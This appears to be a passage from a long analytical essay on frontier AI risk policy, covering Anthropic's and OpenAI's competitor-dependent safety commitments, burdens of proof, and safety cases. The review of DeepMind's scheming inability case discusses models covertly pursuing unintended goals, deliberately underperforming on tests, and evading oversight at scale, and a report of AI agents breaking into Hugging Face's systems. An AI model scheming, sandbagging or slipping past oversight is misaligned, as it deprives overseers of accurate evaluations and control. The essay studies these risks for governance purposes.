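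A decision made by default is also hard to use to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. With Opus 4, it had mainly its own uncertainty to show them, which it admits made a weak case. A competitor with the same test results could adopt a show-danger rule, release a similar model without the safeguards, and correctly say that nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

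## Judging a model's risk alone or relative to rival models

A company may wonder what its precautions achieve if a competitor is going to release a similar model without safeguards. The answer depends on the *baseline*, the situation the company compares its release with. A model's *absolute risk* is the harm we should expect from it, with its safeguards in place, compared with a world that has no such models. Its *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to that already posed by other available models.

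### How the baseline can reverse a decision

Suppose that with no capable models available, the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year is 1 per cent. If just one of two companies released its model, the chance would rise to 3 per cent. If both did, it would rise only to 3.2 per cent, because almost everyone who wanted a model's help with an attack could already get it from the first one released. The first company has released its model. The second will release its own only if doing so adds no more than half a percentage point to the risk.

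| Baseline | Risk without the second model | Risk with it | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capable models | 1% | 3% | 2 points | Hold back |
| First company's model available | 3% | 3.2% | 0.2 points | Release |

The evidence about the second model is the same in both rows. If the second company cannot influence the first, the lower row correctly describes what releasing the second model would change. But a government that could restrict both models should compare 3.2 per cent with 1 per cent. The baseline should include only what the decision-maker cannot change, and a company can easily assume too soon that it cannot change a rival's behaviour.

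A marginal figure can also go out of date. If the first company adds good filters a month later, the second company's model becomes the main source of help for attackers and accounts for most of the 2 points. The second company can then add filters too, unless it has published the weights.

Several developers can each add little risk while the total grows. Once both models are out, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. Those two figures add up to 0.4 points, but together the models raised the risk by 2.2 points, so the other 1.8 points appear in neither company's marginal analysis.

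Small increases can also compound. Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 20 per cent. Each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so after 12 releases the risk could be 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9 times as high, even if every developer followed the rule. A cap on total risk would prevent this, but someone would then have to divide the permitted risk among the developers.

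### Anthropic's rewrite

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy mainly concerned absolute risk. The company described it as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote contained an escape clause. In the policy's first version, from 2023, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection.

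Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement with two lists, which remain in the latest version, 3.4, effective from July 2026. One list sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other gives recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Most of the recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a developer's models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Such an argument is close to what others call a safety case.

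Anthropic's plan is close to the industry recommendation for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the recommendation too. The gap is much larger for models that could automate AI research. The recommendation for these models would probably require security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the weights. Anthropic's plan includes detailed logs of its AI development and ambitious security research, but it doesn't promise to reach that level of security.

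Williams and Freund stress that the change affects Anthropic's future safeguards and did not lower any already in place. Under the old policy, they write, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors were lax. Now it starts from a lower level and promises to go higher only if competitors do so or it has a clear lead. This reverses the default. Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax its safeguards, and now it has to strengthen them only if there is evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

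### When evidence about rivals is unclear

The promises to delay apply only to what the policy calls "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. A clarification from July 2026 sets the earlier pace of progress as the baseline for this second test. A model would therefore not meet the test if AI merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply.

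Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall protection.

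It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay in the meantime.

The table shows what follows from the two promises to delay.

| Rivals' true position | Good evidence | Unclear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay if the safety argument is weak | No promise to delay |
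| All who have or will soon have one can argue that it is safe | Delay if Anthropic's protection is weaker | No promise to delay |
| At least one who has or will soon have one cannot argue that it is safe | No promise to delay | No promise to delay |

Anthropic has not promised to delay when the evidence about its rivals is unclear, whatever they are actually doing. It says it expects to lack the information to know which situation it is in in many cases. Developers keep much of their safety work secret, and Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant developer. If there are five, and Anthropic is 90 per cent confident that each can argue its model is safe, the chance that all five can is only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, assuming the five judgements are independent. To be 90 per cent confident about all five, Anthropic would need to be about 98 per cent confident about each.

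As worded, the promise about a lead is also harder to trigger than to end, because the obligation takes clear evidence to start but lapses once Anthropic stops believing that it is significantly ahead. A rumour about a competitor's new model might be enough to end it.

Suppose the policy instead required delay unless there was clear evidence that a careless rival would soon have a highly capable model. The same unclear evidence would then require Anthropic to wait. This rule would also give the company a reason to find out what its rivals were doing. Under the present rule, learning that they are careful can only add to its obligations.

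The policy does allow Anthropic to pause when it has no duty to, as a revision in April 2026 made explicit. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside its promises. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can therefore be more cautious than its default, but outsiders cannot count on this in advance.

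Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. Its published risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves. Requiring more people to accept the marginal-risk argument is a real check, but the policy sets no standard of proof for them to apply.

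### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's framework has the opposite default, so its safeguards stay as they are if evidence about a rival is unclear. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only after it has "rigorously" confirmed the release. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

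OpenAI's clause is much closer to Anthropic's old escape clause than to Anthropic's present policy. It is also stricter about what the company must show, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement. OpenAI announced the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which presents it as a response to changes in the risk landscape.

The clause has two weaknesses. Its condition about overall risk is itself a marginal test, so several companies could each make an adjustment that added too little risk to matter while the total risk grew. The minimum level of protection also depends on the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 20 per cent, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 30 per cent and still be more protective than the rival, provided it judged that the overall risk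 would hardly change.

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose publicly when this affects the result. A reader of a system card could therefore mistake a judgement about marginal risk for one about absolute risk.

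### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic justified its new policy as a response to a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if they all took some step, but anyone who took it alone would be worse off. People have challenged most of the argument's premises.

The first is that society should care about the total risk, which depends on many developers. That is right, but a company's own models contribute to that total, and marginal analysis can result in no company counting much of their effect.

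The argument then assumes that if one careful developer stopped, others would carry on, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Williams and Freund think a pause might change what the others did. It would be a credible sign that the developer considered the risks serious, and it could prompt action on the collective problem. They think a report that called the risk unacceptably high but still justified release would not have the same effect.

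Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives them some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy responsible practices, partly because these attract recruits. If competitors respond to Anthropic's example this way, it has some control over their behaviour. Anthropic could reply that rivals will copy a practice that helps them hire people but not one that delays them by months. This seems plausible for a long pause, though less so for a short one. Anthropic's example could also lead others to do less. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

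The argument also assumes that a developer who stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and so leave the world less safe. How much it would lose depends on how long it stopped, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which is a drawback of staying in the race. In the two-company example, the second company's safety research would have to lower the yearly risk by more than 0.2 points, plus whatever risk the company added by speeding others up, to reduce risk overall. Anthropic's policy does not estimate either the reduction or the added risk.

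The case for staying also depends on whether careful developers can make powerful AI safe in the time they have. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. If safety research needs many more years than the race leaves for it, keeping a careful company at the front does much less good.

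Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. Anthropic argues that the highest security standards are not yet possible, and Karnofsky also stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took. Williams and Freund respond that if only regulation can solve a collective-action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Karnofsky thinks sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". That is a reason to plan for not having it, but a weak reason to campaign less, since a leading developer's support could make it more likely.

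Anthropic has another justification that does not depend on how rivals behave. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic placed below a threshold based largely on a staff survey, was a close call where this incentive could have mattered, though there is no evidence that it did. Removing those consequences should make it easier to report risks candidly. But a policy that relies on marginal risk may tempt a company to exaggerate how dangerous its rivals' models are.

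Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, agreeing with Anthropic that openness is better than an unworkable promise. They also accept that the old wording led many people to think the promise was binding, and that some have lost trust in Anthropic as a result.

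Their suggestions for further commitments are harder to answer. Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would burden Anthropic much, even if no competitor did the same, so the collective-action argument doesn't justify leaving them out.

### Attempts to change the baseline

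If rivals' behaviour makes a cautious company's sacrifice pointless, the obvious remedy is to change that behaviour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should determine the rules. The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

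Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Whether the comparison is right affects which remedy would work. Suppose an outcome is worth 10 to a company if it and its rival both slow down, 4 if both race, and nothing if it slows down alone. Racing while the other slows down is worth 8. If *q* is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing down is better when

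10*q* > 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above two thirds. Here the obstacle is a lack of assurance, and good evidence about the rival would be enough to overcome it. But if racing while the other slows down is worth 12, it is always the better choice, and the situation is a true prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about the rival then makes no difference, and only something like a penalty for racing, worth more than 4 in this example, would always make slowing down the better choice. Anthropic's competitor commitments suit the first situation, because they promise caution in return for evidence that others are being careful.

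The proposals that followed address both problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Governments and industry would then control the pace together, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If every developer did so and the evaluators could share their findings, Anthropic might get the strong evidence about its rivals that its commitments require.

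The November sequel proposes legislation, including a *speed limit* on using AI to improve AI and a wider system for pacing development. A law that bound every developer would change the baseline. In the two-company example, if the law also kept the first company's model off the market, releasing the second would raise the yearly risk from 1 to 3 per cent. The second company would then hold its model back under either way of measuring risk, even with no new evidence about the model itself.

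Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days for the law. Anthropic did not make these steps conditional on strong evidence about its rivals, so it evidently thinks it can accept some delay alone.

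Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerously advanced AI. Waiting 14 days for each would then add 84 days, while the waits proposed for the law would add about 12 to 18 months. Anthropic fairly describes its wait as an experiment and a small first step, but rivals have little safety reason to match such a short delay.

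The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree. Anthropic has set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

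A US law would also not bind developers in other countries, so their models would stay in the baseline. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Both think the United States should not let China win a race, but they disagree about what to do by default. Amodei would keep developing while seeking cooperation, whereas Lifland would stop until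 it was clear that cooperation had failed.

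## Requiring developers to argue that a model is safe

In most of the cases so far, the company that built a model also decided whether there was enough evidence to release the model. A stricter rule would make the developer persuade someone else that the model is safe enough. In an April 2023 forum post, *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash objected that some people who test models seemed to follow the opposite rule, counting a model as safe if they found nothing wrong. Akash wanted developers to produce evidence of safety for review by a government or government-approved body. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) made a fuller proposal. A regulator would list the catastrophes of concern and set an acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that they kept the risk below that level.

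Akash's first reason was that permanently losing control of AI would be far worse than getting its benefits some years late. In the threshold formula, this makes M much larger than F, so a small chance of danger is enough to justify restricting a model. This is a reason to count doubt against release, but it does not explain why the developer, rather than a government laboratory, should have to resolve that doubt.

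### Why the developer

The simplest argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they create the risk. Someone who wants to build a dam above a village has to show that it will hold, rather than leaving the villagers to prove that it will burst. In another forum debate in 2023, a sceptic denied that societies usually treat inventions this way. The sceptic said that companies were free to sell leaded petrol, asbestos and the insecticide DDT until people had seen the harm, and that the United States began to require proof that medicines were safe only in 1938. The sceptic wanted targeted rules for AI once people understood the technology better. The sceptic's account of past practice is fair, but leaded petrol and asbestos are poor examples to follow, since both did enormous harm before governments acted. An opponent replied that Western countries already require safety certification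 for houses, bridges and children's toys. The sceptic answered that those rules draw on decades of experience and came only after people had started to see harm. The opponent countered that modern risk assessment tries to identify hazards in advance.

One participant suggested dividing the burden. People who fear a technology would first have to show that it could be dangerous in principle, and each maker would then have to show that its own version was safe. This works like a legal presumption that applies once a party has proved a basic fact, and it means the maker of a spelling checker wouldn't have to prove anything. The sceptic thought this made sense as a reason to review particular models, but not as a reason to halt AI development. The UK government's tests of the Astra models have surely satisfied the first step for hacking, but people still disagree about whether anyone has satisfied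 it for a model escaping its developer's control.

Developers hold most of the existing evidence about their models' safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers learn about their models before anyone else and may know things that are hard to convey even under a duty to share information. By itself, this supports only a burden of production, the duty to hand over what they know. The reason to give them the burden of persuasion too is that much of the evidence needed does not exist yet, and a developer that loses when the evidence is inconclusive has a reason to produce more.

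However, a developer that holds the evidence can also choose which results to show. In the earlier worked example, a test caught 60 per cent of dangerous models and cleared 90 per cent of safe ones, and a clean result lowered the chance of danger from 5 to 2.3 per cent. Suppose the developer runs three such tests independently and shows the regulator only one that came out clean. A dangerous model will produce at least one clean result 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent of the time, and a safe model almost always will. The chance of danger is then still about 4 per cent. If all three tests come out clean and the regulator knows that there were only three, it falls to about 0.5 per cent. A requirement to argue that a model is safe therefore needs to include disclosure of every test, even those the developer abandoned.

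Since developers profit from a release, it seems fair that they should pay for the testing. But a strict rule would also hurt users by delaying useful products. Akash had offered the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model, and one reader objected that it had often kept back medicines that were comparatively safe and highly effective. The reader preferred aviation regulators. Another replied that too much caution in aviation costs mostly money, whereas AI regulators, like the FDA, would be accused by some critics of blocking good products and by others of approving bad ones. The losses from delay should be counted in F. A larger F lowers the confidence that a developer must reach before release, but it moves the burden of proof to the public only if a false alarm is worse than a missed danger.

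Finally, developers can usually do the most to reduce the danger, since they can retrain a model, add filters or limit access. Buhl and colleagues argue that a duty to achieve a safe outcome by any means rewards developers for inventing better safeguards, whereas a fixed list of safeguards gives them no reason to go beyond it and may soon be out of date. But developers don't control all of the danger. Whether a criminal can use a model to start an epidemic also depends on whether DNA suppliers screen their orders and how fast hospitals respond. It is reasonable to hold a developer responsible for its model and safeguards, but less so for how well everyone else has prepared.

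### Whether the duty amounts to a ban

The most serious reply to Akash was that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. If regulators enforced the duty literally, the critic wrote, they would ban AI development. Otherwise, they might demand a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to write, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never uses a racial slur. Another reader preferred the phrase "burden of evidence" and expected companies to report how hard they had looked for problems without finding any. Akash conceded that nobody yet had a concrete answer about what evidence would be enough.

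A duty to show that a model is safe can amount to a ban, depending on the standard of proof and the best test available. In the worked example, a clean result left a 2.3 per cent chance that the model was dangerous. A developer that had to show safety with 95 per cent confidence could release the model. If the law required 99 per cent, no developer with only that test could release any model, even a safe one, until someone invented a better test.

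Some proposed standards are far stricter. Wasil and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons and for the risk of AI systems escaping human control. In a sample case, Buhl and colleagues treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of an event that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that a system's risk is below that level would take about 30 million years of use without such an event.

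Wasil and colleagues point to nuclear power, where designers of US reactors must show that damage to the core is likely to occur less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers calculate this figure largely from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so a developer could claim to meet such a limit today only by making assumptions it could not support. If regulators applied these limits strictly, the requirement would amount to a ban, as a critic of the requirement might object.

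Buhl and colleagues think sufficiently advanced systems should stay off the market until developers can make an adequate argument that they are safe. They acknowledge that a system could in theory be safe enough without anyone being able to show it, but they find it hard to imagine a real example. For now, they suggest that a regulator could have the power to require these arguments but not to block a release, which would let it learn how to judge them. They also think developers can handle the paperwork, because only a handful of well-funded companies build frontier models. That is a good answer to the worry about burdening small companies, as long as the law exempts them.

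### How a safety case works

Such an argument usually takes the form of a *safety case*, which Buhl and colleagues describe as a document in which a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly followed detailed design rules, which critics thought gave them too little reason to consider what else could go wrong. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents, and critics think a weak one can create false confidence.

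A developer builds a safety case in four steps:

1. It states the objective, meaning what "safe enough" requires, and the scope, meaning which system, which users and for how long.
2. It breaks the objective into claims that together would mean the objective had been met.
3. It gives arguments for why those claims are sufficient and why the evidence supports them.
4. It attaches the evidence, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer works.

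Reviewers assume the system is unsafe and ask whether the safety case shows otherwise. Anthropic's old rule-out policy had the same default, but a safety case has to go further. If a developer argues that its model is below the company's own capability threshold, it must also explain why models below that threshold are safe enough.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through its own servers for a year. The developer's objective is that the model should not make a serious break-in at a well-defended company appreciably more likely. It argues that the model lacks the ability, because the model failed all 300 attempts on varied practice networks. Buhl and colleagues call this an *inability argument* and expect most early safety cases for AI to use one. The table lists the claims this argument depends on.

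| Claim | The developer's support | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The danger comes from the model acting alone | A short discussion of how attackers work | An assumption that it gives skilled attackers little help |
| It succeeds in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts on the practice networks | 300 failures in 300 attempts | No gap, at 95 per cent confidence |
| A success rate below 1 per cent is low enough | None | An assumption that attackers will try only a few times |
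| Real networks are at least as hard to break into | The testers' opinion | An assumption that the practice networks are realistic |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Two weeks of work with standard tools | An assumption that criminals will do no better |
| The model was trying to succeed | None | An assumption that it did not hold back |
| It will not become much more capable during the year | A forecast | An assumption that new tools will add little |

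Only the claim about the practice networks rests on firm evidence. Each of the others is to some extent a default, because the developer treats it as true until a reviewer finds a reason to doubt it. These defaults favour a finding of safety, even though reviewers are supposed to start by presuming danger. Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. For example, if each attack had a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who attacked 100 networks would have a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

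More testing of the same kind would not help much, because even 3,000 straight failures would provide no more evidence about whether the practice networks resemble real ones. A reviewer can check how much the case depends on an assumption by reversing it. If we assume that the model was holding back, nothing else in this case shows that it is safe. The developer should therefore either find evidence on whether the model was holding back or tell the decision-maker that it has none.

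Inability arguments also fail once models gain the ability, as OpenAI's Astra models have for hacking. The developer must then argue that its safeguards prevent the harm or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither argument had well-established methods to support it.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. According to DeepMind, a model could do such harm only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind concluded from its tests that the model did not have both abilities.

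In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case as if a release depended on it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and publishing its tests, but found serious gaps.

The most interesting gap is in the argument that a model would need such exceptional skill at hiding. DeepMind's premise was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and it cited "threat modelling and examples" as support. The reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or data, only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind inferred from this that a model under similar oversight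 would need similar skill. The reviewers called this an "intuitive analogy".

The reviewers also offered counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as a mark of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss is well above it. Both failures were accidents that required no concealment, so they don't show how often a saboteur would get past ordinary controls. They do show that those controls can fail, which is enough to refute a premise that severe harm cannot happen.

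Barrett and colleagues add that models differ from employees in ways that matter for oversight. They work faster, may produce more than people can check, and tend to fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would sabotage the company. A company with 1,000 employees should expect about one saboteur, surrounded by colleagues who might notice. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model would sabotage the company. The company will probably have no saboteurs, but it could have 1,000. Its long experience of coping with single bad employees is therefore weak evidence that it could cope with that many at once.

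The analogy served as a default assumption in this safety case, and reversing it changes the conclusion. If one ordinary-looking change can do severe harm, a model may need far less skill at hiding than the most skilled humans have, so showing that it lacks their level of skill no longer shows that it is safe. DeepMind could still rely on its tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers judged that both sets of tests gave moderate support to claims about the test tasks and only weak support to claims about real use. They declined to quantify this support because the estimates would have been highly subjective.

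DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument but still expected it to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated how likely those doubts were to matter nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The objection is fair, because these omissions leave readers unable to judge how serious each doubt is.

Some of the reviewers' demands were harder to meet. They faulted DeepMind for not ruling out that the model had underperformed on purpose, and their method requires resolving every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Probably no developer of a frontier model could meet that standard today, so the objection about a ban applies here too. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or meant it as exploratory research, for which their standard would be too high. They present the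 gaps they found as typical of the field.

### Keeping a safety case valid

A safety case that is sound when written can be wrong six months later. DeepMind's case relied on a model lacking certain abilities. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to build some of them, because a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation. They wanted the case to state what behaviour would make it invalid. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a more permissive default. If a model stayed below an alert threshold, the company assumed that models it developed before the next regular tests would also stay below the corresponding critical level.

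Aviation has the opposite default for the software tools that engineers use in certifying the programs that run on aircraft. A standard called DO-330, as explained in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), determines when approval of a tool lapses. If nothing has changed, the approval stands. If only the tool's operating environment has changed, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must work out what the change affects and requalify those parts.

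Under a similar rule for AI, a safety case would lapse when the developer retrained the model, connected it to new tools or opened it to new users, unless the developer showed that the change made no difference. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues partly follows such a rule. It leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model and for some further training, and it requires a new case once the model has used up that margin.

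The comparison with aviation fails because AI developers cannot easily show that a change made no difference. Engineers can trace aircraft code back to written requirements and forward to tests, so they can often tell which earlier results still hold. A trained model has no such chain, and it may answer the same request differently each time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not even know when the model changes. Developers who analyze a change honestly will therefore often find that they must repeat most of the tests, which makes the aviation default much more expensive for AI.

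Zietsman recognises this problem and proposes applying the aviation rules to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its standing instructions, instead of to the system itself. Each document would state which events would make it invalid. Companies could do this now at little cost, but an up-to-date set of instructions does not show that the model follows them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A duty to produce documents is a burden of production, and it becomes a burden of persuasion only if someone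 has the authority to reject them.

### Producing evidence before verifying claims

The post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but criticizes safety cases. It argues that staff who set out to show that a model is safe will be less likely to look for signs that it is not, especially if their company would very likely go ahead anyway. It proposes that companies instead publish *risk reports*, which would give the strongest evidence on both sides. Outside experts would review each report and comment on anything the company had removed from the public version.

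The post also describes a good objection to replacing safety cases with risk reports. When evidence is scarce, a failed safety case means the company cannot show that its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, but a risk report based on the same evidence may find no compelling sign of danger and so seem to support continuing. The replacement could therefore change the default from stopping to continuing without anyone having decided to change it. The post suggests that a risk report could include a safety case along with criticism of it, and that developers should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. With both additions, a risk report seems better than a safety case alone.

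Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that there is much to verify yet in companies' claims about risk. Cotra argues that lasting safety from loss of control will probably require industry-wide technical standards. To agree on those, people need to know how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. But companies' claims on these subjects are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Even an auditor who confirmed every claim would therefore establish little. Cotra concludes that the most urgent task is to produce far more evidence, with outside investigators forming and testing their own hypotheses instead of checking the company's.

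Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, whereas now they learn about them mainly from public documents that leave out the practical details. Independent scientists could help set standards, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from moving fast. Readers could also judge the investigators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra admits that investigators will never be able to publish everything, partly because companies have trade secrets.

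This is a good answer to the problem of selected evidence, since outsiders would help decide what to look for, but it is less convincing as a reason to delay safety cases. The reviewers could see that DeepMind's argument depended on an analogy because DeepMind had written down its premises, and the gap shows what evidence to collect next. Developers could write safety cases now to find such gaps, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, even if nobody should rely on the cases yet.

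The evidence also needs some verification. Tang (2026) observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot confirm that the system a company tested is the one it released, or that a test's record is complete. Cotra accepts that other scientists would generally have to trust investigators not to lie, but does not want them to have to trust the investigators' judgement too.

Anthropic has gone some way towards what Cotra wants. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to company hardware, offices and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove material only in categories fixed in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.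 *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The terms Neely lists cover what METR may publish, but not what Anthropic must do if METR finds Anthropic's evidence unconvincing.

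## Who must prove what under AI laws

METR can say publicly that it finds Anthropic's evidence of safety unconvincing, but only a law can then keep the model off the market. Laws on dangerous products mostly follow one of three designs. Under *prior approval*, a company may not sell a product until it convinces a regulator that the product is safe enough. Under *prohibition*, the company may sell the product until a regulator proves that it is too dangerous. Under *disclosure*, the company must report what it knows about the danger, but the product does not have to pass a safety test.

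Suppose testing leaves a 35 per cent chance that a new model is too dangerous, and the regulator treats a claim as proved only if it is at least 90 per cent likely. Prior approval would keep the model off the market, prohibition would allow its sale, and disclosure would allow its sale but require the 35 per cent estimate to be made public. Most laws mix these designs, so for each one we need to know what claim is at issue, who has to prove it, to what standard, and what happens if nobody can.

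### Drugs and chemicals

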